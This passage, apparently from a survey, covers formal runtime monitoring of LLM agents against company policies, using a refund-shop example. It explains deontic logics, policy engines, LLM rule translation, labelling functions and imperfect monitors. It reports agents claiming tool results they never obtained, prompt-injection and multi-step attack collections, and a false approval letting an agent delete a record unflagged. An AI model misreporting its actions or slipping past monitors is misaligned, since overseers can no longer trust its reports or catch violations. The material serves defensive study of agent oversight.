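□(promise → M(¬pay, approve))

□((F pay ∧ pay) → A(report, late)).

After promising a refund above $500, the agent must not pay it until a supervisor approves. If it pays while this is forbidden, it must report the payment before "late", the event that marks the end of the 24 hours. Rule 3 now refers directly to the violation of rule 1, so the shop doesn't have to repeat the conditions that make a payment illegal. The ban also stays in force after a violation, so a second unapproved payment counts as a second violation.

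A device called a repeater renews a duty at each step until a stopping event occurs or another rule cancels it. In one example, people who test positive for a disease must stay in quarantine until they test negative. Other rules impose a fine for leaving, let them leave in an emergency, and cancel the duty when the lockdown ends.

Soldà and colleagues also handle dilemmas. People who test positive and go into quarantine must report their quarantine before they test negative, but they must not report it while they are violating it. Someone who delays the report and then breaks quarantine may be both obliged and forbidden to report at the deadline. In standard deontic logic, this is a contradiction. DeoTEL allows it as long as the trace shows whether the person reported, because an auditor can then see which of the two duties the person violated.

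In the full logic, deciding whether a set of rules has any consistent outcome is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the length of the rules. But Soldà and colleagues identify a smaller fragment that covers all the examples in their paper, and show that a program can translate rules in this fragment into LTL without making them much longer. This suggests a compromise between the positions of Governatori and of Alechina and colleagues, in which people write rules in a language that has obligations and permissions, and a program compiles them into LTL.

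The shop couldn't use DeoTEL yet. Soldà and colleagues cover only a single agent, and they planned an implementation based on existing software but hadn't built it. Their deadlines are events, so the trace would again need a clock. The logic also has no variables for refunds, so the shop would need separate propositions for each refund.

### AgenticRei and the engines that companies use

Companies mostly control what software may do with policy engines, programs that receive a request and return a decision. Joshi and colleagues argue that three of the best-known policy languages, XACML, Rego and Cedar, cover only permissions and prohibitions. Their alternative, AgenticRei, builds on Rei, an older policy language that also has obligations, waivers (called dispensations) and rules about which other rules take precedence.

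AgenticRei intercepts each tool call or message to another agent before it takes effect. It reduces each one to a subject, an action and a resource, such as "refund agent, pay, refund 1234", and looks for matching rules. It then permits or blocks the action, without using the language model to decide. Actions that no rule covers and requests that cause an error are also blocked. In preliminary tests on one machine, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds.

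Joshi and colleagues give five example policies. The simplest lets agents read public documents and forbids them to delete user records, and they accept that Rego and Cedar can express it. The others use features that they consider missing from current engines:

- Obligation: an agent may install software on a company's computers but must then notify the head of security. AgenticRei registers the duty with a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it.
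- Precedence: agents may not export regulated data, but a permission for agents with a credential from the compliance office overrides the ban. A separate statement names the two rules and gives the permission priority.
- Classes: a ban on reading health information automatically covers every type of record that the company classifies as health information, including types it adds later.
- Waiver: in a policy for bank payments, an agent must report large transactions to the authorities within 15 days, unless the other party is legally exempt.

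For rule 1, the shop could forbid refunds above $500 and let a permission for refunds with a supervisor's credential override the ban. Rule 3 fits less well because it applies to a payment that the agent had no permission to make, while the obligations in these examples arise from actions that AgenticRei has permitted. AgenticRei would block the payment. The shop could instead permit unapproved payments on condition that the agent reports them, but they would then no longer be violations. Rule 2 is also awkward, because its clock starts when a parcel arrives rather than with an action by the agent.

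The claim about existing engines is too broad, at least for XACML, a standard from the industry consortium OASIS. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) lets a policy attach required actions, called obligations, to a decision. The program that enforces the decision must deny access unless it understands all of these obligations and can carry them out. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that develops XACML further, keeps this requirement. In one of its examples, a doctor may write to a patient's medical record provided that someone emails the patient.

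Joshi and colleagues acknowledge XACML's obligations later in their paper and make a narrower claim. XACML's obligations are instructions to the enforcing program, and XACML doesn't track a duty from its creation to its fulfilment or violation. For rule 3, the shop could use XACML to make the payment system send finance a report with every large refund. But to give the agent itself 24 hours to report, the shop would need another program to store the duty and track the deadline. XACML doesn't define any standard obligations, so whoever writes the policy and whoever builds the enforcing program would have to agree on what "report within 24 hours" means.

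XACML also has ways to resolve conflicts. A policy can specify that any refusal wins, that any permission wins, or that the first applicable rule decides, and OASIS allows users to define their own methods. Under the first-applicable method, a policy writer could imitate a waiver by listing a permission with no duty for exempt customers before the general permission that includes the duty. The standard methods don't let the writer name two particular rules and state that one outranks the other.

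Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, Rego queries can test whether data violates the expected state of a system. According to the engine's documentation, a policy can also return any structured data, not just a yes or no. The shop could therefore write a policy that returns "allow" together with "report to finance by 14:00 tomorrow". Joshi and colleagues are right that Rego has no built-in obligations, but it may still be able to express them this way. The program that receives the answer would have to keep track of the duty.

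They describe Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, as having no obligations and only one way to resolve conflicts, in which a prohibition always overrides a permission. On that description, their claim fits Cedar better than the other two.

Joshi and colleagues call several of their policies "inexpressible" in existing engines, but they argue from examples and don't prove it. A proof would have to show that no Rego policy could return the same decisions and duties. That seems unlikely to be true, because Rego can return arbitrary data. The examples do show that AgenticRei makes some rules shorter and easier to inspect. An auditor can look up which rule had priority over which, and each decision is logged with the policy version in force at the time.

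AgenticRei is still a prototype. It only simulates credential verification, and Joshi and colleagues are still connecting it to the software that companies use to run agents. They also have not settled what should count as proof that an agent has fulfilled a duty. One option they propose is a signed receipt from whoever was owed the action, which for the shop would be finance. Writing the policies currently takes expertise in both governance and formal logic, and they suggest that a language model could write a first draft from a company's written rules.

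## How do written rules and free-text actions become logical statements?

Before a monitor can check anything, the refund shop must translate its English policy into formulas and its agent's messages and tool calls into propositions such as "pay" and "approve". A language model can do either translation. The shop translates each rule once, so somebody can read and test the formula before it takes effect. But it has to translate the agent's actions throughout the day, and nobody is likely to check the resulting propositions until an alarm goes off.

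### From policy text to formulas

Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, built a system that translates a university's rulebook. They used Mistral 7B, a small open model, without training it further. A program splits the documents into sentences. The model sorts each sentence into obligation, permission, prohibition or no rule, then writes each rule as a formula. "Students must register before classes begin" becomes

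∀x (Student(x) → O RegisterBefore(x, Classes)),

where O means "obligatory". A conventional program then turns the formula into a check that a computer can run on the university's records.

The model identified the right type for 86.9% of the rulebook's 443 rules, but a program that always answered "obligation" would have scored 69.5%, because 308 of the rules were obligations. The model did worst on permissions, misclassifying 22 of the 75 as obligations. Kaewsawee and colleagues attribute these errors to the word "may", which can grant permission or express uncertainty, as in "the parcel may arrive late".

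In the shop, this mistake would produce false alarms. If the policy allows the agent to add a $20 voucher to a refund, and the model translates this as an obligation, the monitor reports a violation whenever the agent doesn't add one. Rule 1 is a harder case, because the model has to turn "may pay" into a prohibition on paying before approval.

The system's accuracy also depended heavily on the style of the text. On 200 clauses from lease contracts, its F1 score for recognising permissions fell from 0.78 to 0.04. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a system misses cases or reports false ones. Leases often grant permission with the phrase "Tenant shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as a sign of an obligation.

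Larger models also rely on such words. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) asked several models whether sentences expressed obligations. GPT-4o found an obligation in 2% of everyday, common-sense sentences. When they added "must", "should" or a similar expression to the same sentences, it found one in 98%. These words also influenced people, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 5, people rated such sentences 3.33 on average, compared with 4.90 for GPT-4o.

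The test mainly asked whether a sentence is "deontic", a term a linguist might apply to any sentence containing "must". But the bias remained when Park and colleagues asked whether the sentence demands compliance in all cases. The opposite error, missing a real obligation, matters just as much to the shop. When sentences about genuine duties lacked the usual words, GPT-4o recognised only 6% of them as obligations. A model may therefore treat the policy "refunds go out within five days" as a description of what usually happens. The shop can help prevent both errors by writing "must" in every rule and avoiding it in advice.

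Even when the model gets the type right, the formula can fail in other ways. Kaewsawee and colleagues obtained a well-formed formula for 351 of the 443 rules. Most of the failed rules were long sentences with several clauses or bullet points. The model also invented names. For 15 rules from the European Union's data protection law, its names matched the standard vocabulary in one case, compared with 11 when the system made it choose from a list.

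A wrong name is dangerous because it causes no error message. Suppose the formula for rule 1 forbids "issueRefund" but the labelling function labels payments "pay". The formula can then never become False, so the monitor reports no violation however many refunds the agent pays without approval. The shop should first choose one list of names and use it for both translations.

### How well do models reason about rules?

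A model that translates a policy has to understand how its rules relate to each other and apply to particular cases. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested simple inferences of this kind on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3 models and Phi-4. In one set of 640 problems, the models judged whether a single statement about obligation or permission follows from another. GPT-4o answered 84% correctly without examples and 97% after seeing one example of each inference pattern.

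Most of the models had trouble inferring that an obligatory act is permitted. GPT-4o, for instance, answered that "You can choose to take care of your health" does not follow from "You must take care of your health". The test counted this as an error, but the answer is defensible, since "can choose to" suggests that one may also choose not to. Ozeki and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to such wording, which makes permissions hard to translate even for a careful reader.

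Without examples, GPT-4o was right on 94% of the problems that agreed with common sense and 72% of those that contradicted it. This gap matters for company policies because many internal rules, such as a $500 limit that applies to refunds but not to vouchers, seem arbitrary to outsiders. A model may follow common sense instead of the written rule.

Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DEONTICBENCH*, set more realistic problems. Their 6,232 tasks cover US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. A model receives the rules and the facts of a case. It either answers directly or writes a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, which a solver then runs. Dou and colleagues picked out a hard subset in each area and tested eight general-purpose models on it. The best results were:

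| Task | Hard cases | Best score | Model and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of federal tax owed | 35 | 44.4% correct | o3, writing a program without examples |
| Whether a claim about tax follows from the law | 30 | F1 of 70.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering directly |
| Baggage fee | 80 | 90.8% correct | o3, writing a program after seeing examples |
| Outcome of an immigration appeal | 28 | F1 of 71.5 | GPT-5.1, answering directly |
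| Yes-or-no question on housing law | 78 | F1 of 46.8 | GPT-5.1, writing a program after seeing examples |

F1 here is averaged over the two possible answers and runs from 0 to 100. All eight models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. Dou and colleagues chose the cases for their difficulty, so the scores don't show how often a model would mistranslate an ordinary refund policy.

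Many programs ran without errors but gave the wrong answer, so a formula that passes a syntax check may still be wrong. In housing law, more than nine in ten failures came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common mistake was applying the right rule to the wrong facts, such as an incorrect filing status. Worked examples raised the accuracy of o3's programs on baggage fees from 18.5% to 90.8%.

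Language models can also write the event calculus rules that determine when an agent's duties start and end. In *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026) had leading models write such rules from short plain-English descriptions of protocols for voting, electronic commerce and formal debates. They report high predictive accuracy. They use the language model only to write the rules, because having it reason about every message in a busy system would be slow and expensive. They compare the generated rules with hand-written ones to estimate how much work a person would need to do to correct the generated ones.

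The shop should expect to correct some formulas, and it can find mistakes by running each one on cases with known answers. Dou and colleagues accepted a reference program only if it ran and gave the right result. For rule 1, the refund trace should produce "violated" at 14:00 on day 4, and a version with an approval that morning should produce "satisfied". The shop also needs a case in which a supervisor approves a refund but the customer decides to keep the goods. If the monitor reports a violation there, the model has probably translated "may pay" as "must pay".

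Alamdari and colleagues avoided this first translation in their experiments. They wrote the formulas by hand for two of their three test environments and converted existing machine-readable rules for the third. Their results therefore concern the second translation, from actions to propositions.

### The labelling function

Alamdari and colleagues define a labelling function as

L: (I × O)⁺ → 2^P.

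I is the set of possible inputs to the agent, O is the set of its possible outputs, and P is the list of propositions that appear in the rules. The function takes the whole sequence of inputs and outputs so far and returns the propositions that are true at the latest step. For the refund agent, P might contain "promise", "parcel", "approve", "pay" and "report". The function should return {promise} for the message on day 1, {parcel} on day 3 and {pay} at 14:00 on day 4.

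The function receives the whole history because one message is often unclear on its own. For example, "Yes, that's fine" doesn't show what was approved without the question before it. The definition doesn't specify how the function works, so it could be a few lines of code, a trained classifier, a language model or a person.

### When does a message count as a promise or an approval?

A labelling function needs a standard for what its labels mean. The philosopher John Searle gave such standards a general form, "X counts as Y in context C". A printed piece of paper counts as money in the United States, and a raised hand counts as a bid in an auction but not in a classroom. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned this idea into a formal logic in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996). They write

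A ⇒ₛ B

for "A counts as B in institution s". If A happens, B is true for the purposes of s, and other institutions may see it differently.

The refund agent's message on day 1 is a fairly clear case. Writing "send it back and we will refund your $620" to a customer who wants to return something counts as creating a commitment. This depends partly on context, since the same words wouldn't create one in a draft that the agent never sent or in a message asking a supervisor whether the wording was acceptable. "We will refund your $620 if the item passes inspection" would create a commitment with an extra condition, and the monitor mustn't start the five-day clock until the item has passed.

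Suppose the shop had told its agent never to promise refunds. Jones and Sergot distinguish the power to bring about an institutional result from permission to do so. A priest may have the power to marry a couple even if the church forbids it. The marriage is then valid, although the church may punish the priest. Similarly, the agent's message could bind the shop even though sending it broke a rule, so the monitor should record both the new commitment and the violation. Companies can't assume that a forbidden statement has no effect. Alamdari and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statements.

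Approvals depend even more on context. The refund trace contains none, but suppose that someone had written "sure, go ahead" to the agent. Whether this approves the $620 refund depends on who wrote it, when, and in answer to what:

| Writer | Question from the agent | Does "sure, go ahead" approve the refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, before the payment | "May I refund $620 on order 1234?" | Yes |
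| Supervisor, before the payment | "May I tell the customer that the parcel is here?" | No |
| Supervisor, before the payment | "May I refund order 1234?" | Only if the shop accepts approvals that name no sum |
| Supervisor, an hour after the payment | "May I refund $620 on order 1234?" | Too late to satisfy rule 1 |
| Customer | "Shall I send the $620 to your card?" | No, the customer has only agreed to receive the money |

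The shop could put its standard into a counts-as rule:

from(m, s) ∧ supervisor(s) ∧ answers(m, q) ∧ asks(q, r, a) ∧ agrees(m) ⇒ₛₕₒₚ approve(r, a).

In words, a message m counts as approval of refund r for amount a if it comes from a supervisor s, answers a question q about that refund and amount, and expresses agreement. Most of this can be checked without a language model. The login system records who sent the message, and the message thread shows which question it answers. If the agent has to request approvals through a form, the refund and the amount are in named fields. Only "agrees" requires a person or a model to read the text, and the shop could avoid that by having supervisors click a button to approve.

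When designers haven't arranged this, the number of approvals depends on where a labelling function looks for them. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) searched STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which a series of innocent-looking steps leads an agent to do harm. Tool names suggested an approval in 6 attacks. A loose search for words of approval in the users' messages found 70, and a stricter one found 39. An approval came before the harmful step in only 3 cases, and a later one couldn't have authorised it.

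### When the context is wrong

A labelling function can identify an action correctly and still be wrong about what it counts as. Suppose a company gives an agent a hacking exercise and tells it that every machine it can reach is simulated, but a configuration error has connected the test system to the internet. The agent then uploads a malicious software package to a public repository that turns out to be real.

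Uploading the package counts as progress on the assigned task if it happens in an exercise, but as an attack on whoever installs the package if it happens on the internet. A monitor that took its context from the instructions would identify the command correctly but still label the upload as permitted.

A monitor therefore needs its own evidence about the context, such as the address of the computer on the other end of a connection. The shop faces a smaller version of this problem if it tests its agent on imaginary orders. A test payment doesn't count as a real payment unless somebody has left the payment tool connected to the real bank. The monitor can find out whether the payment was real from the bank's records, but not from the word "test" in the agent's prompt.

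### What the agent says it did

The agent makes the promise on day 1 by saying it, so the message is itself the event that the monitor needs. But "I have refunded your $620" is only a claim about a payment, and the claim may be false.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) measured how often agents report results from a tool without having executed any tool call. He examined 33,583 traces from 13 agents, built on models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5, that used simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. Depending on the model, this happened in 0 to 42.5% of traces. Gurram regards these rates as lower bounds.

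Much of the fault lay with the program that ran the agents. It was designed for models that write a tool call, wait for the result, and then answer. Some models wrote the call and a final answer together. The program accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call, so the answer reported a result that no tool had returned. Better software would prevent many of these cases, and the rates don't apply to agents that run in a different program. But a shop that buys its agent may not know how the program running it behaves.

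The false claims were convincing. Three people labelled 100 of the traces as right or wrong, given only a description of each task. Gurram compared the majority's labels with those of a checking program that used the record of executed calls. The two sets of labels differed on 18 traces. In 8 of these, the agent had described a plausible result without using a tool.

An agent's score can depend heavily on the evidence used to judge it. On one set of 306 traces, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% by a crude comparison of its answers with reference texts, but 5.6% when Gurram's program checked the calls and their results.

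In the refund case, rule 3 is the most vulnerable to a false message. If the agent had written "I've let finance know" at 15:00 on day 4, a labelling function that relied on the message would have returned "report", and the monitor would have marked the rule as satisfied. The function should return "report" only when finance's system has received one. A log of tool calls can also mislead, because the call that a model writes may differ from the one that the program executes. In another of Gurram's experiments, the program changed one argument after the model had written its call, for example from London to Manchester in a weather request, and an auditor who read only the model's version would have missed the change.

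### Labelling by name, by code and by language model

The simplest labelling method uses only a tool's name. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into five kinds of risky action by searching their names for words such as "delete" for deletions and "send_money" for payments. They compared the results with labels they had assigned by hand to 54 tools. The method assigned 30 risky labels, of which 27 were correct, giving a precision of 0.90. It missed 5 of the 32 correct labels, giving a recall of 0.84.

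An earlier version of the word list included "ack", short for "acknowledge", to detect approvals. But "ack" also occurs in "slack", the name of a messaging service, so the program treated 595 calls to `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` as approvals. Each false approval switched off every later alarm in its run. The word "transaction" caused the reverse problem because tools that only looked up past transactions counted as payments.

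Kekatos and colleagues corrected these errors, then tested how much their results depended on the remaining ones. They ran the same monitor with four ways of assigning tools to kinds of action. Besides STAC, they used AgentDojo, a collection of recorded runs in which some agents obeyed instructions that an attacker had planted in their data:

| Assignment of tools | AgentDojo attacks flagged | Ordinary AgentDojo runs flagged | STAC attacks flagged |
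|---|---|---|---|
| By the corrected word list | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| With hand-assigned labels for the 54 tools | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Ignoring tools that fit more than one kind | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |
| Adding the missed labels but removing none | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |

The AgentDojo attacks in the table are those that succeeded. More accurate labels helped the monitor find more attacks, but also caused many more false alarms. These alarms came from broad rules that forbade any payment or message to an outsider without earlier approval. Once the labelling function recognised more of these actions, the monitor flagged more of them, including legitimate ones.

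A tool's name also leaves out most of the information needed to apply the refund rules. The shop's agent uses the same tool to pay refunds of $40 and $620, but only the larger one requires approval. Hand-written code can read the amount, the order number and the time. Gurram's checking program works this way, and it also recognises the same date or hour when it is written differently. The program disagreed with the human majority in 18 cases. According to the simulated tools' true results, the program was right in 16 of them, and the other two were ambiguous.

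This accuracy comes with extra labour and limited coverage. Gurram needed a separate piece of code for each of 38 kinds of request, and excluded tasks with relative dates such as "tomorrow". The program therefore could not check even a simple promise to refund the money tomorrow.

A language model can read such a promise. Alamdari and colleagues gave models a description of each action together with the propositions, and asked which propositions were true. They tested six models, from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three simulated environments:

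| Environment | What the agent does | Share of labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | Delivers packages by truck | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| TextWorld | Prepares a meal | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| ScienceWorld | Carries out a task with a thermometer | 0.98 to 0.99 |

Even with labels like these, a formal monitor found violations more reliably than a language model that judged the whole log by itself. The size of the labelling model mattered in TextWorld, where Qwen scored 0.87 and the others at least 0.98, but it made almost no difference for the trucks. Alamdari and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that some of the truck labels depend on earlier steps, such as whether a space in the truck is still free, and a stronger model can't recover that from a description of one action.

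The method would probably be less accurate on customers' messages, because these figures come from short commands in games and puzzles, with no hints, sarcasm or half-promises. A single accuracy figure can also hide important errors. If only one message in a hundred contains an approval, a labelling function that never reports an approval is right 99% of the time but useless for rule 1.

| Method | Use in the shop | Likely mistake | Result in tests |
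|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Telling payments from harmless lookups | Ignoring the amount and the recipient | Precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.84 for Kekatos and colleagues |
| Hand-written code | Amounts, order numbers and dates | Failing on wording that the programmer didn't expect | Right in 16 of 18 disputed traces for Gurram |
| Language model | Promises and expressions of consent | Misreading the context | Between 0.77 and 0.99 of labels correct for Alamdari and colleagues |

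The shop can combine the methods. Code can label the payment, the parcel's arrival and the report to finance, which all leave structured records. The language model then labels only the promise and, if there is no approval form, the supervisor's reply. It should save the sentence it based each label on, so an auditor can check the label without reading the whole conversation.

### How small errors add up

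A labelling function that is right 99% of the time may still be too unreliable for a long run. Take the rule that every message must be courteous, and suppose that the agent sends 200 messages, all of them polite. If the labelling function wrongly calls a polite message rude with probability e, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n messages is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

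With e = 0.01 and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The same formula gives these chances for other cases:

| False labels per message | 20 messages | 200 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over 200 messages, the labelling function could make at most one such error in about 3,900 messages. "Always" rules are this sensitive because one such error makes the formula permanently False. Restarting the formula after each verdict, as Alamdari and colleagues suggest for imprecise labels, lets the monitor continue but doesn't remove the false alarm.

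In rule 1, a false label can instead hide a violation, because one message wrongly labelled as an approval satisfies the rule permanently. If the agent exchanges 50 messages with various people before making an unapproved payment, and the labelling function has a 1% chance of mistaking each message for an approval, the monitor has an almost 40% chance of missing the violation. The shop can reduce this risk by having the labelling function consider only messages from supervisors.

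A second labelling function also helps against false labels. Suppose the monitor accepts a label only when both functions agree, and their errors are independent. If each is wrong 1% of the time, both are wrong on about one message in 10,000, and the chance of a false alarm in 200 messages falls from 87% to 2%. But the monitor then misses more real events. If each function recognises 95% of the real approvals, both recognise only about 90%, and in some of the remaining cases the monitor will wrongly report that the agent paid without approval.

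Real errors are rarely independent. Two language models may misread the same ambiguous sentence in the same way, in which case the second adds little protection. A single labelling function also tends to repeat its own mistakes, as the word list did with "ack". Clustered errors spoil fewer runs than the formula predicts, but each affected run contains more of them. They are also easier to fix, since removing "ack" from the word list corrected 595 labels.

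People can dismiss false alarms by checking the few steps behind each one. But a false approval prevents an alarm, so nobody is prompted to check it. To find false approvals, the shop would have to read the approvals for a sample of the large refunds that the monitor passed.

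## What must be recorded before a violation can be detected?

A labelling function can only label events that reach the monitor. Suppose the shop's payment system logs every payment, but supervisors approve refunds in conversation. The monitor then receives a record of each refund the agent pays, but not of whether a supervisor approved it.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, describe a monitor by the yes-or-no questions it can answer about each step of a trace, such as "did the agent pay more than $500?". Two traces look the same to the monitor if every question has the same answer at every step. The verdict on a norm is then:

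- Violated, if every trace that looks the same as the actual one violates the norm.
- Obeyed, if every such trace obeys it.
- Undefined, if some violate it and others obey it.

A monitor is imperfect for a norm if its verdict is "undefined" for at least one possible trace. These verdicts resemble the three used with LTL, but an LTL monitor compares possible futures, while this one compares possible pasts. LTL's "undecided" verdict is often resolved as the agent acts, but an "undefined" verdict remains until somebody supplies more evidence.

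The same monitor can be perfect for one norm and imperfect for another. A monitor that observes promises, parcels, payments and reports but no approvals is perfect for rule 2, which doesn't mention approvals. The refund trace looks the same to it as one in which a supervisor approved the $620 on the morning of day 4, so the verdict on rule 1 is undefined. The verdict on rule 3 is also undefined, because the agent had to write to finance only if the approval was missing. The event calculus monitor reported violations of both rules only because it treats an unrecorded approval as missing.

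### The closest rule the monitor can judge

The shop could supply the missing observations from its own records or another party's monitor. When this is too expensive or impossible, Alechina and colleagues replace the norm with the closest one that the monitor can judge. Every violation of the new norm must also be a violation of the old one, so that nobody is punished unfairly. Among the norms that meet this condition, they choose the one with which the monitor misses the fewest violations of the old norm.

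In their example, a road has a speed limit of 60 mph and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can only tell whether a car is going faster than 70, so the closest norm it can monitor bans driving at 80. Under this norm, drivers who break the limit by going 70 are not fined, but no one is fined for driving at the legal speed of 60.

The general method replaces each part of a norm by something observable and always gives the agent the benefit of the doubt. A prohibition (cond, P(φ), d) becomes

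(cond⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺).

Here φ⁻ is the broadest observable condition that guarantees φ, and d⁺ is the narrowest observable condition that d guarantees. The new ban therefore starts no more often than the old one, covers no more behaviour, and ends at least as early. An obligation becomes (cond⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻), which starts no more often than the original, is at least as easy to fulfil, and has a deadline no earlier.

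In rule 1, d is the supervisor's approval. If the monitor observes nothing related to approvals, an approval could have happened at any step, and d⁺ is "true". The ban then ends as soon as it begins, so the closest norm forbids nothing. The closest norm to rule 3 never comes into force, because the monitor can never rule out that a payment was approved. Without evidence about approvals, the monitor can't safely report a violation of either rule.

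Indirect evidence can help. Suppose supervisors can approve refunds only while logged in, and the monitor sees who is logged in. The closest norm now forbids the agent to pay more than $500 until a supervisor has been logged in at some point since the refund came up. If no supervisor was logged in between day 1 and the payment on day 4, the monitor can report a violation of rule 1 with certainty. If one logged in on day 2, even if only to check the holiday rota, the monitor cannot report a violation.

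The shop might prefer to flag every payment above $500. This would catch every violation of rule 1, but would also wrongly flag every approved refund above that amount. That may suit an auditor who will check each case, but not a system that imposes penalties automatically.

### Choosing what to observe

Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, objects that the norm can't always be changed, since people who monitor a contract or a law aren't free to rewrite it. Criado's monitor leaves the norms as they are and selects which observations to make with its limited resources.

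One example is a smart home with three rules: nobody may turn the thermostat up, turn it down, or open a window while the air conditioning is on. A control unit that records every use of the air conditioning costs 5, a window sensor costs 1, and the owner has a budget of 5. Criado values a set of sensors S by how much of each norm n it covers:

v(S) = Σₙ (elements of n that S reveals) / (all elements of n).

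A norm's three elements are the regulated action, the condition that starts the norm and the condition that ends it. The control unit reveals all the elements of the two thermostat rules and two of the three elements of the window rule, so its value is 1 + 1 + 2/3 = 8/3. The window sensor reveals only one element of one rule, so its value is 1/3. The sensor is cheap but can't detect any violation by itself, because an open window breaks the rule only if the air conditioning is on. The owner should therefore spend the whole budget on the control unit.

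With many sensors, finding the best set within a budget takes too long. Criado's monitor builds one set by repeatedly adding the most valuable sensor that still fits the budget, builds a second by choosing sensors with the most value per unit of cost, and keeps the better set. This guarantees at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32%, of the best possible value, and the result is usually much closer to that maximum.

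The monitor also draws conclusions from what it observes. For example, if somebody turns the air conditioning off, it infers that the air conditioning was on. The monitor reports a violation only when it is certain of one. To detect an omission, it must therefore observe every occasion on which the agent could have done the required act. In the shop, the absence of a report is evidence of a violation of rule 3 only if the monitor can see all the reports that finance receives.

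Criado tested the monitor in randomly generated simulations and on four standard sets of planning problems. It detected 83% to 89% of the violations and fulfilments that the best possible choice of sensors would have revealed, a comparison that was feasible only in small simulations. It also detected 7% to 29% more than a monitor that bought as many cheap sensors as it could. In the larger simulations, the budget had this effect:

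| Budget, as a share of the cost of all sensors | Norms the monitor could always judge | Norms it could sometimes judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 14% |
| 40% | 52% | 19% |
| 60% | 67% | 18% |
| 80% | 79% | 15% |

A competing monitor predicted the agents' next actions and switched sensors at every step. It did slightly better than Criado's monitor in the random simulations, but Criado's detected at least 17% more in the planning problems. Because the competing monitor switched constantly, it also couldn't establish that an agent had failed to perform a required act, since the act might have happened while the relevant sensor was off.

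The norms in these tests were random, so the percentages don't apply to a shop. Criado assumes that observations may be incomplete but are never wrong, which isn't true of labels from a language model. The method still gives the shop a sensible way to set priorities. For example, a register of approvals would help with both rule 1 and rule 3.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues examined whether existing records of LLM agents contain enough information for a monitor. Besides AgentDojo and STAC, they used R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Without running any agents, they converted the recorded tool calls into logical events and replayed them through MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic.

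They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action:

1. Destroying something, for example by deleting a file or cancelling a booking.
2. Switching off a protection.
3. Moving money.
4. Sending information to others.
5. Operating or reconfiguring a device or system.

The first rule is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a)),

where ◆ means "at some time up to now". In one STAC attack, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes the record. The monitor ignores the first two calls, counts the third as an approval and raises no alarm. A run in which the agent sends data out without any approval does trigger one.

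The main results for AgentDojo come from runs of GPT-4o without any defences:

| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 attacks (71.8%) | The collection has none |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 unsafe records (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The logic itself worked reliably. Two other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness and one with a different algorithm, also reported 347 violations in STAC.

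The figure for R-Judge is low because most of its unsafe records involve leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice, where the harm lies in the meaning of a text. A monitor that checks only the kind and order of actions can't tell a helpful message from a dangerous one. About 29% of the attacks in STAC also depend on the content of a text, and the monitor can flag these only from the act of sending the text.

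AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the condition "with an earlier approval" is never met, and the five rules flag every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts. Like flagging every payment above $500, this approach also flags legitimate actions. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where honest users also move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, which involve fewer such actions, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

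Across 22 models, the monitor flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of harmless runs.

The shop can stop an attack only if the alarm comes in time. For GPT-4o, the first alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in 17.7%. The monitor missed the remaining 29.9%. The early alarms typically came only one call ahead, and since the rules flag any risky action, some may have been triggered by a legitimate step. The replay also can't show what an agent would have done if the monitor had blocked it.

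### Tying the rule to the payee

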